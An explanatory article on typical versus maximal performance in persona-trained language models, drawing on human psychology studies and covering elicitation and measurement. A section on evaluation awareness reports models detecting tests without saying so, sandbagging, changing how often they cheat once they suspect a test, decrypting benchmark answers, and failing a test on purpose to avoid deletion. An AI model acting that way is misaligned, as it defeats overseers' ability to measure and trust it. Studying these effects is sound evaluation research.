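# Typical and maximal performance in persona-trained language models

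## What are typical and maximal performance in a language model?

A language model's typical performance is how well it does on average in ordinary use. Its maximal performance is how well it does under the best conditions that the rules of an evaluation permit. The terms come from psychology, where they distinguish how well people usually do from how well they do when they try their hardest. They are useful for language models because developers train chat assistants to speak as a character, often a warm, modest, brief and careful one, and most users only talk to the model in that character. A character that keeps its answers short may leave out things the model could have got right, in which case everyday conversations understate the model's ability.

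### From text prediction to a character

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers adjust the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, articles, code and web pages. The result is the base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires substantial abilities. For example, a network needs something like the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some representation of what each character wants to continue a story.

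A base model is of limited use as a product because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question, as in an exam paper. A developer can get somewhat helpful replies by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the network write the assistant's next turn. Post-training makes this reliable. Developers run the network on many such dialogues and adjust the weights so that helpful, accurate replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. Marks and colleagues think this stage mostly refines one character, the Assistant, of the many the network learned to imitate in pretraining. They are unsure how complete that account is, but the distinction between typical and maximal performance does not depend on it.

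A model's persona is the character it presents in conversation, including its tone, traits and stated values. Persona prompting means asking for a persona in the text the model receives, often in a system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation starts. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Persona training, also called character training, changes the weights so that the persona appears by default, without instructions. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes prompting as surprisingly effective but unstable, and training as more work with a stronger effect. Companies use persona training in real products. For example, according to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the company trains its assistant Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

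Most companies do not publish their full recipes, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open one. The researchers write roughly ten first-person statements describing the character. A second, "teacher" model receives these statements in its prompt and answers a set of questions in character, while the model in training answers the same questions plainly. Training then makes the in-character answers more probable and the plain ones less so. Finally, the model generates descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on those too. Their eleven example personas include a nonchalant assistant that keeps advice simple and a remorseful one that plays down its own skills, and either could plausibly score below its ability. The recipe starts with a model that has already been through post-training, which is best called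 the original model because "base model" properly means a model that has not.

### Why one model has many scores

Evaluators usually measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice. Others call for free text, which a person or another language model marks against a written guide. Whether a benchmark score measures typical or maximal performance depends on how the evaluator ran the model.

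Part of the variation is chance. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. A model with the same weights can therefore answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because of technical effects such as how a provider batches requests. Because of this variation, evaluators ask a model each question several times.

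The rest of the variation comes from conditions that somebody chose. Elicitation is the general name for prompting, sampling, tools, extra computation or further training that an evaluator uses to draw out better performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical methods:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
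- tools such as a command line or internet access
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator keeps the best
- a scaffold, meaning a program that calls the model repeatedly to refine its work
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers

Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much working they produce before they answer.

### The definitions of T, M and G

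Take a set of tasks and a marking scheme that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Then:

- **T**, typical performance, is the mean score over ordinary uses at the product's default settings.
- **M**, maximal performance, is the expected score under the best permitted conditions. If C is the set of conditions the evaluator may use, M is the largest expected score that any member of C yields on the same tasks.
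- **G**, the performance gap, is M − T.

If C includes the default settings, M cannot be lower than T, so G cannot be negative, though noise can make its measured value negative. M and T are both averages, so one brilliant answer among a hundred poor ones does not count as M unless the permitted conditions include a way to select it.

Measuring T requires care over what counts as "ordinary uses". Real users ask vague questions, leave out facts and change the subject, and they seldom set multiple-choice tests. T also reflects both capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), which evaluators often try to separate, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) does. For example, a model with a strong tendency to be brief can lose marks on a question it has the knowledge to answer.

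M is harder because it has no value until somebody fixes C. The number of attempts alone can change it a lot. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt. One attempt scores 0.6 on average. With five attempts, the correct answer gets a majority about 68% of the time and appears at least once about 99% of the time. The 99% is useful only if the task provides a way to identify the correct answer. A programmer can run five candidate programs and keep the one that passes its tests, but a patient with five conflicting diagnoses has no such check. If the model instead always gets the same six questions in ten right and always misses the other four, T is still 0.6, but extra attempts add nothing.

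Researchers have defined the ceiling differently even when only the wording of the prompt varies. *State of What Art?* (2024) scores the model on the whole task with each prompt template, and calls the highest score the maximum performance and the mean the average performance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a more generous ceiling, the share of questions the model gets right under at least one paraphrase, alongside a strict measure, the share it gets right under all of them. Reaching the generous ceiling would require choosing the best wording separately for each question, which nobody can do without already having the answers. This ceiling also rewards luck, since a system that guessed at random each time on four-option questions would be right at least once in ten wordings about 94% of the time. M as defined here is closer to the template measure, because the evaluator picks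 the conditions first, ideally on a separate set of questions, and then scores the model.

An evaluator probably can't be sure of having found M when C is broad. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes how hard it is to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. A measured M is in practice a lower bound on the true one, and it means little unless the evaluator states the methods used and the money spent. A score of 0.9 is incomplete by itself, but another evaluator can check or beat it if the report adds that the model had one attempt, high reasoning effort and no tools, after two days of work on the prompt.

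### Three explanations of a low everyday score

When a persona-trained model does worse in everyday use than people expected, the ability may be **damaged** or **masked**. If it is damaged, training changed the weights in a way that lost something, and the score stays below the original model's even under strong elicitation. A masked ability goes unused by default because of the persona's habits, but returns under elicitation. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) similarly separates what models can reconstruct when an evaluator deliberately draws it out from what they produce under standard conditions.

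The last possibility is **sandbagging**, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. Masking involves no such strategy, since a model that habitually gives two-sentence replies gives them to everybody, whether or not the score has consequences.

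Sandbagging also differs from damage and masking, which lower T itself and so give real users worse answers. A model sandbags when something suggests a test, so the evaluator's estimate of T can be too low while real users get better answers than the estimate implies. Sandbagging can also lower the estimate of M, which makes the measured gap between T and M misleadingly small.

### An invented example

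Suppose a company trains a chat model to be friendly and brief. An evaluator asks it ten medical questions at default settings, and it answers six correctly. When the evaluator tells it to reason at length before answering, it answers nine correctly. Ten questions are very few, so suppose also that both figures hold up as averages over many repeats. Then T is 0.6, M is at least 0.9 under these rules, and G is at least 0.3.

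The score of 9 is strong evidence against damage as the explanation for three of the four missing answers, since one sentence in the prompt brought them back. Training may have damaged the knowledge needed for the tenth question, or the original model may never have had it, and only a test of the original model can settle which. But if the company's customers need two-sentence answers, then answering correctly in two sentences is itself an ability that training could have damaged, and the long-form score provides no evidence about that ability.

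Because the explanations predict different results, the evaluator can learn more by varying the prompt further or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples.

| Explanation | If the evaluator changes the prompt | If the evaluator fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged ability | Requests for length, care or an exam style barely help. The same questions stay wrong. | Lessons in style do nothing. Lessons in medicine help slowly, and mostly on the topics they cover. |
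| Masked ability | Any prompt that lifts the habit of brevity raises the score, whether or not it mentions a test. | A few thorough answers on unrelated subjects may be enough, because the model only has to lose a habit. |
| Sandbagging | The score moves with hints about who is testing and what will follow from the result, even at a fixed answer length. | A few correct answers may bring a sudden jump, including on topics the examples did not cover. |

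If these predictions are right, brief fine-tuning helps distinguish damage from sandbagging and masking, and hints about testing help distinguish sandbagging from masking. But fine-tuning on medical questions can also teach medicine, so a higher score afterwards is good evidence of hidden ability only if the training examples were few and did not cover the final questions. A model that underperforms strategically might also keep doing so despite a new prompt or further training, which would make it look damaged.

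The example also doesn't show whether the persona caused the gap. If the original model also scored 6 by default and 9 with long reasoning, the extra reasoning would account for the whole gap, and the friendly persona would not have lowered performance. If the original model scored 8 by default, persona training would have lowered the everyday score by two answers in ten. A large G therefore shows that everyday use understates the model's ability, but attributing the gap to the persona requires a comparison with the original model.

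### Who needs which number

A hospital choosing a product needs T measured under its own conditions. Its staff will type hurried questions into the supplier's interface, and a score that an expert reached after two days of prompt-writing is a poor guide to the answers they will get. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends mean accuracy for typical-case performance and test conditions close to real use. If the hospital can write the system prompt and set the reasoning effort for all its staff, it should do so before measuring, since good defaults close some of the gap between typical and maximal performance. It will probably want the strict measure as well, because an assistant that is right under one wording and wrong under another is risky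 on a ward.

Assessing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a power grid requires measuring its maximal performance (M). The average chat is not relevant, because someone attempting these things will not stop at the default settings. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation accordingly, as one that should yield an upper bound on how badly a given model could score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, adds a reason that applies beyond misuse. What is possible today only at high cost and under favourable conditions may soon be common, so measuring M gives early warning.

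The assessor's choice of C depends largely on the threat. A novice with a chat window can try different wordings, while a well-funded group with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, so the same model has a higher M for the group than for the novice. Developers who sign the EU code commit to elicitation at least as strong as that of the misusers relevant to the risk, and to tools and scaffolding that match the model's expected use.

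Models can rank in one order by T and the opposite order by M. Suppose one model has a T of 0.80 and an M of 0.85, and another has a T of 0.60 and an M of 0.95 (these figures are also invented). The hospital should buy the first model. If the tasks were dangerous, the assessor should worry more about the second, even though it looks weaker in conversation.

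## What have psychologists found about typical and maximal performance in people?

The distinction between typical and maximal performance began as a way of sorting psychological tests. The American psychologist Lee Cronbach drew it in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949, second edition 1960). Tests of maximal performance, such as an arithmetic paper or a test of job knowledge, measure how well people do at their best, so the examiner encourages candidates to score as high as they can. Tests of typical performance cover habits and choices, or in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). In his example, an employer wants to know whether an employee stays courteous in her daily work, when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

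A test of maximal performance only works if the candidate wants to do well, so psychologists need separate methods for people who fake incapacity. A test of typical performance can be distorted because job applicants have a reason to describe their habits as better than they are. Some interviewers try to avoid this by posing dilemmas in which the employer's preferred answer is not obvious.

### From tests to jobs

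Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) applied the distinction to work itself. Their theory starts from the idea that job performance depends on ability and motivation. Ability is fairly stable, but motivation can vary from hour to hour, and it involves three choices: whether to work on the task at all, how hard to work, and how long to keep going. They argued that a situation brings out maximal performance when it meets three conditions, each of which constrains one of those choices:

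- People know that somebody is evaluating them, so it is risky to do anything other than the task.
- Somebody has told them to do their best and they accept the instruction, so they work hard.
- The evaluation is short enough that they can easily stay focused until the end.

In a typical situation, people are not thinking about being evaluated, nobody has asked them to make a special effort, and the work goes on for a long time. Most real situations fall between typical and maximal, so researchers can usually say only that one is more maximal than another.

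If the three conditions work as intended, everybody tries hard, so the remaining differences in performance come mostly from ability. An ability test should then predict maximal performance better than typical performance, while a measure of motivation should predict typical performance better. Whether the three conditions are meaningful for a language model is a separate question.

Researchers studied supermarket cashiers, whose typical and maximal performance can be measured on the same work. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of cancelled entries per shift. They measured maximal performance by speed and accuracy during several timed periods when the cashiers knew they were being watched. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the maximal measures correlated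 "only slightly" with the typical ones.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures are related. It is near 1 when the people who do best on one measure also do best on the other, and near 0 when a score on one is little help in guessing the other. Correlation is separate from the performance gap. If every cashier scanned exactly two more items a minute under observation, the gap would be two items a minute and the correlation would be 1. The slight correlation among the cashiers means that the fastest people under observation were often not the fastest on an ordinary shift.

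Supervisors may see more maximal than typical performance. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) recounts that supervisors' ratings of the cashiers were more closely related to maximal than to typical speed and accuracy. This could happen if cashiers sped up when a manager was nearby.

DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1993) then found that general mental ability predicted cashiers' maximal speed slightly better than their typical speed. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but such a small one is weak support for the claim that motivation almost stops mattering when people are observed.

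The distinction could still matter a good deal for hiring. Cascio and Aguinis point out that applicants usually take selection tests under maximal conditions, but employers judge the tests by how well they predict ordinary work. They think this mismatch may help explain why it is hard to develop tests that account for more than 25% of the variation in job performance (a correlation of about 0.50).

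### Five observed minutes in a long session

The cashier studies did not measure motivation, so they could not show that it rises when people know somebody is watching. Klehe and Anderson tested this directly by recording how people worked as well as how much they got done. They recruited 150 student volunteers and got usable data from 138. Each participant played an employee of a computer retailer who had to look up competitors' prices. After ten minutes of practice, some questionnaires and a 13-question knowledge test, participants spent an hour and a half finding products in two real online catalogues and typing in the prices. The researchers had blocked the quick-search functions, so participants had to click through the catalogues and tell apart monitors whose names differed by a single letter. Eight people quit early, mostly because they were bored.

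For most of the session, participants worked alone on computers that had games and internet access. They did not know that software was recording their actions. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came back, watched them work for five minutes and left. This created a relatively maximal period between two typical ones. Neither steady improvement from practice nor steady decline from boredom would produce a peak in the middle period.

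The table gives Klehe and Anderson's main results. The efficiency score is higher for people who planned their searches well, for example by looking up all the printers at one retailer before moving on.

| | First unobserved period | Five observed minutes | Second unobserved period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
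| Efficiency of searching | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Correlation of performance with time on task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with clicks per minute | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of performance with enjoyment of the task | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of performance with efficiency | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

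When the experimenter was watching, participants found correct prices between a quarter and a third faster, spent more of their time on the task and clicked more often. Their clicking slowed over both unobserved periods and held steady over the observed one, although five minutes is too short for much of a decline. As Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli had predicted, performance under observation correlated less with effort and enjoyment, and more with knowledge and efficient searching.

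Several other results count against the idea that motivation explains the whole difference. Effort still mattered under observation. Time on task correlated with performance at 0.41 and helped predict it even after the researchers accounted for knowledge and efficiency.

Klehe and Anderson also tested which measures helped predict a person's unobserved performance once their observed performance was known. For the first unobserved period, only the measures of effort in that period helped, as the theory requires. For the second, efficiency helped as well, so changes in effort were not the full explanation. Participants searched less efficiently under observation than in the second unobserved period. The researchers suggest that the experimenter's presence distracted participants or made them anxious.

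Average effort went up under observation, but people differed in how hard they tried as much as before. The standard deviation of time on task was 24 percentage points in both the first unobserved period and the observed period. This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that the conditions push everybody's motivation up to a similar high level.

The experimenter never explicitly told participants to do their best, so a stronger manipulation might have come closer to what the theory describes. The task was also dull, and Klehe and Anderson expect that people who enjoyed the work would show a smaller gap, or perhaps a reversed one. In another experiment, Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels (2007) found that maximal conditions can lower performance on a task that people think is difficult or have not yet learned properly, so meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that people will perform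 at their best.

### What noisy measurement does to a correlation

In the price-search experiment, observed performance correlated at 0.65 with performance in the first unobserved period and at 0.49 with performance in the second. Part of the shortfall from 1 is due to noise, so these figures overstate the difference between typical and maximal performance. At 0.87 correct prices a minute, a participant finds only about four prices in five minutes, and a single awkward product can change the score by almost a quarter.

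Psychologists describe noise with a number called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If a measure has a reliability of 0.75, chance accounts for a quarter of the variation. Researchers often estimate reliability by internal consistency, which reflects how strongly scores on the parts of a measure correlate.

Suppose that each measured score is a true score plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors make each measure more spread out but add nothing to what the two have in common, so they pull the correlation towards zero. If r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the two reliabilities, the measured correlation r equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁₁ × r₂₂). Dividing by the same quantity gives an estimate of the true correlation:

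corrected correlation = r / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Klehe and Anderson report internal consistencies of 0.75 for performance in the first unobserved period, 0.69 for the observed period and 0.67 for the second unobserved period. The corrections are then:

- first unobserved period and observed period: 0.65 / √(0.75 × 0.69) ≈ 0.90
- second unobserved period and observed period: 0.49 / √(0.67 × 0.69) ≈ 0.72

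A low raw correlation can therefore exaggerate the difference between typical and maximal performance. Even if the two were identical, measures as noisy as the first pair would correlate at only about 0.72, and the experiment found 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that about 73% of the people in the top half on one measure are also in the top half on the other. The share would be about 86% at a correlation of 0.90 and 50% with no correlation.

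I would not put much weight on the exact corrected values, because the same formula gives an impossible correlation, above 1, for the two unobserved periods. It turns their raw correlation of 0.73 into 0.73 / √(0.75 × 0.67) ≈ 1.03. This could result from chance variation in a sample of 138, reliability estimates that are slightly too low, or errors that are not independent (a participant with a headache would do worse in both periods). The correction also doesn't affect the gap itself. Participants found more correct prices a minute when they were observed, regardless of how consistent their ranking was.

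### Teamwork over a term

Klehe and Latham studied a more realistic setting than an hour and a half in a laboratory, which is a poor substitute for months in a job. They looked at the teamwork of 167 students in the first term of a Canadian MBA programme. Four or five fellow students rated each person from 0 to 4 on 13 behaviours, such as coordinating upcoming work with the rest of the group.

The typical rating came from the student's study group and covered the whole four-month term. Students did not know beforehand that they would receive this rating. The maximal rating came from a different group after a five-day project, in which students knew that their peers would rate them and that the ratings would count towards a grade. Five days is long for a maximal situation, but the researchers wanted the raters to see enough behaviour to judge. To check that the two situations felt different,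 they had students rate their own awareness of evaluation, effort and focus. The average was 3.16 out of 4 for the project and 2.90 for the term, a small difference in the expected direction.

Klehe and Latham measured ability with a test of knowledge about teamwork and a test of practical judgement. They measured motivation by interviewing 79 of the students about their past choices and what they would do in future situations. They then fitted a statistical model that used ability and motivation to predict each kind of performance. Only ability predicted maximal performance, and the model accounted for 42% of the variation in it. Ability and motivation predicted typical performance about equally, and together accounted for 32% of the variation.

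This result is closer to the original theory than the price-search result, where effort still mattered under observation. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured motivation. Klehe and Anderson recorded effort during the work, while the MBA interviews covered intentions and past choices, which are only indirect measures of how hard a student worked on one project. The interview measure of intentions was also noisy, with an internal consistency of only 0.50, which makes a real link harder to detect. I therefore doubt that the MBA study shows that all students tried equally hard during the project. The ratings also did not vary significantly less in the project than over the term, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that maximal conditions even out motivation.

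The average rating was 3.37 for the project and 3.20 for the term, a small but statistically significant difference. The two ratings correlated at 0.34. Correcting for unreliability raises this only to 0.35, because both ratings had an internal consistency of 0.96. This is weaker evidence that typical and maximal teamwork differ than it appears, because internal consistency measures only how well the 13 items agree with one another. Different people supplied the two ratings, and if a second panel of classmates would have rated the same student differently, that disagreement also lowers the correlation. If the reliability across panels were, hypothetically, 0.60 for both ratings, the corrected correlation would be 0.57.

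### The pooled estimate and Sackett's objection

Beus and Whitman (2012) combined the existing studies in a meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, and estimated the correlation between typical and maximal job performance at 0.42. If both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people in the top half on one would be in the top half on the other, so knowing how somebody does at their best is only moderately helpful in predicting their ordinary work.

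The size of the correlation between typical and maximal performance depended on the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. Three time-related factors made no meaningful difference. This could mean that keeping an evaluation short matters less than Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli supposed. *A Multiple-Task Measurement Framework for Assessing Maximum-Typical Performance* (LaHuis, Mangos and colleagues, 2007) supports this by reporting an experimental method that induced sustained maximal performance. However, maximal periods in this literature have mostly lasted between a few minutes and a few days, so there is little evidence about whether people could sustain maximal performance for months.

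Beus and Whitman also confirmed that ability is more strongly related to maximal than to typical performance. They found the same pattern for openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas. Ployhart, Lim and Chan (2001) had already found that openness among Singaporean military recruits was linked mainly to their maximal performance as leaders. These findings suggest that maximal performance depends on personality as well as ability.

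How informative the figure of 0.42 is depends on whether the underlying studies compared typical and maximal performance fairly, and Sackett thought that few of them did. In a passage from his 2007 review, quoted by Klehe and Latham, he said that researchers should measure both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time, using reliable measures. He concluded that little research had directly addressed how strongly the two are related.

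Klehe and Latham describe several flaws in studies of typical and maximal performance. Some researchers measured a different kind of behaviour in each condition. Others took maximal performance from an assessment centre, where candidates work through exercises in front of assessors, and typical performance from another source. A low correlation between the two may then show only that the exercises differ from the job. When researchers take the two measurements at different times, people's skills may have changed in between.

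Another shortcut is to use somebody's best score from ordinary work as the maximum, which confuses ability with luck. In Sackett's example, he can make seven free throws out of ten when he concentrates, so a lucky run of ten does not make ten his maximum. Maximum performance, as he meant it, is a level that a person can produce on demand. The definition of M for language models excludes lucky answers for the same reason.

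Pooling studies doesn't remove these problems if many of the studies share them. The type of measure and the setting both affected the correlation in the meta-analysis, as we would expect if some of the apparent difference between typical and maximal performance came from comparing unlike things. I suspect a fair comparison would usually give a correlation somewhat above 0.42, though still well below 1 for work that depends heavily on sustained motivation.

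The price-search experiment meets most of Sackett's requirements, since it used one task and one measure within a single session, although its five-minute measure was not very reliable. His other complaint, that a short laboratory study cannot capture long-term performance, applies to it. The MBA study covers a whole term and uses the same rating scale for both conditions, but the contrast between the conditions is weak and each had different raters.

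## Does the human distinction carry over to language models?

The definitions of typical and maximal performance carry over to language models, since they require only that a model can do better than it usually does. The psychological theory behind them fits language models much less well. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli expected people to perform at their best when they know somebody is evaluating them, have agreed to try hard, and need to sustain that effort only briefly. These conditions work by raising motivation. In a language model, awareness of a test can raise or lower a score, appeals for effort do little on average, and a short time limit is more likely to hurt than help.

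### Knowing about the evaluation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, as part of the work behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, giving it a score of 60%, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

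Anthropic's own, narrower figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. This is the share of test transcripts in which signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript. A judge then scores it from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more indicates such a connection. The share was lower for earlier models, at 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and the 43% do not conflict, because a model can suspect a test and carry on exactly as before. Neither figure measures whether awareness made the model do better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of that.

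Models that suspect a test often don't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The commentary *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes research that translated models' internal activity into text and found unspoken suspicion in 26% of coding benchmarks and 16% of safety tests, but in less than 1% of normal use. The coding figure matters most for measuring ability. If a model suspects a test in a quarter of benchmark runs but almost never with real users, a benchmark at default settings may not measure its typical performance, even if the tasks match what users ask for.

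Theory about human performance predicts that people do better when they know they are being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. They compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

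Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the correct objective raised it substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. An agent's understanding of what a test measures therefore seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. Similarly, a learner driver who thinks the examiner is grading speed will do badly even when trying hard.

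Another possible explanation for the bare announcement's lack of effect is that the agents already suspected a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses this logic in a study of whether models' values bias their answers. The study added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. If the models had already silently assumed this, the note should have changed nothing, so a change in the bias is evidence that they had not.

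For at least one recent model, a single line did make a large difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work. The line also hinted at the objective, because "agent behaviour" suggests that conduct counts, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's. The cheating result probably also applies to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

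These experiments measured conduct, and there is much less evidence about ability. The known cases point in both directions:

- **Higher scores.** Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is no evidence of skill at searching.
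- **Lower scores.** IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.
- **Lower scores with the same ability.** If cheating earns marks on a badly designed task, a model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test will score less than one that cheats.

Evaluators should vary and report a model's awareness of being evaluated, and they can't treat that awareness as a sign that the model is at its best.

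### Asking the model to try hard

Telling people to do their best takes little effort and often works. Many users have tried something similar with chatbots, by offering tips, making threats or explaining how much the answer matters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better when threatened.

In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this by giving several models difficult multiple-choice questions, with and without promises of money or threats. They repeated each question many times to average out chance. Tips and threats generally had no significant effect on the overall score. They did change scores on individual questions, sometimes by a lot, raising some and lowering others, but the researchers saw no way to predict the direction in advance.

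A likely reason for the null result is that the network performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, with or without a threat. An instruction to write out the working adds computation because it makes the model produce more tokens before its final answer. But such instructions have become less useful. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by the same group, found that step-by-step instructions brought modest average gains in ordinary models and very little in models that already reason before they answer.

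Maximal performance in humans also requires that people accept the instruction to do their best. A chat model will readily reply that it will do its best, but that reply is just more text and isn't evidence that the rest of the answer will differ.

The Wharton tests used general-purpose assistants from 2025, so they don't show how a model with a strongly trained persona would respond. A model trained to be brief might not improve when offered a thousand-dollar tip, yet answer much better when asked for a full explanation. Evaluators should probably spend more time on instructions about how to do the task than on urging the model to try harder.

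### Short duration in a model that does not tire

Short tests help people because attention and enthusiasm run out. Nothing comparable runs out in a language model, because its weights stay fixed while people use it and each new conversation starts from the same state. If an evaluator asks ten thousand questions in separate conversations, the model should do as well on the last thousand as on the first, provided they are equally hard.

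Performance can still fall with length for other reasons. In a long conversation, the model has to take more and more earlier text into account. Long tasks also offer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake. It then completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In this example the hundredth step is as reliable as the first, so the lower completion rate isn't a sign of fatigue. An evaluator can distinguish accumulated risk from a fatigue-like decline by starting fresh runs at a late step and checking whether the success rate recovers.

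Time limits also have the opposite effect on a model that writes out its reasoning. A short limit may cut off the reasoning that leads to the right answer, so an evaluator looking for the model's best performance should usually allow more time and tokens than an ordinary user would.

### What could stand in for motivation

In Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli's theory, motivation consists of choosing whether to work on a task, how hard to work and how long to continue. Several features of a language model partly serve the same function.

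The amount of computation a model uses is the closest equivalent to how hard and how long a person works. More computation often raises scores, and an evaluator can measure it by counting tokens. But a person decides how hard to work, while the evaluator or the product's designer largely decides how much computation a model may use.

A model's refusal resembles a person's choice not to work on a task. A model that declines a chemistry question scores zero on it, however much chemistry it knows, and more reasoning time may not change that. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

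A persona's habits, such as brevity or constant hedging, affect what kind of answer the model starts to write. They can make it perform below its ability, much as low motivation does in people, but without any reluctance. A model may instead do badly because a low score serves its goal, like the model that failed a test to avoid deletion. The closest human counterpart is faking incapacity.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological tests to language models, raises the general problem of construct equivalence, which is whether a concept means the same thing for a model as for a person. "Motivation" appears not to, because the features that stand in for it in a model are independent of one another. An evaluator can set reasoning effort to its maximum and still get a refusal, or remove the refusal and still get a two-sentence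 answer. So no single setting can make ability the main source of differences between scores, as full motivation is supposed to do in people.

### Does a model have anything to hold back?

A sceptic could argue that it is a mistake to apply the distinction to language models, because a model has no effort to withhold. Given the same text, the network computes the same probabilities every time. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses a related argument made by the linguist Roni Katzir in 2023. Katzir held that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. People can often correct a slip of grammar if they have more time, but Katzir thought that extra time and resources would not help a language model.

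The part about time and resources has not held up. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, but current models routinely produce many tokens of reasoning before answering. Hu and Levy had already pointed out that such reasoning, or a few worked examples in the prompt, can correct errors.

The sceptic is right that a model has no hidden reserve of effort in a given run. But a performance gap is only a difference between what a model can do and what it does, and measuring it doesn't require any assumption about effort. A car driven only in second gear, for example, can go faster than it does. Effort is the usual explanation for the gap in humans, so without it an evaluator has to find out which condition made the difference.

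### Competence and performance

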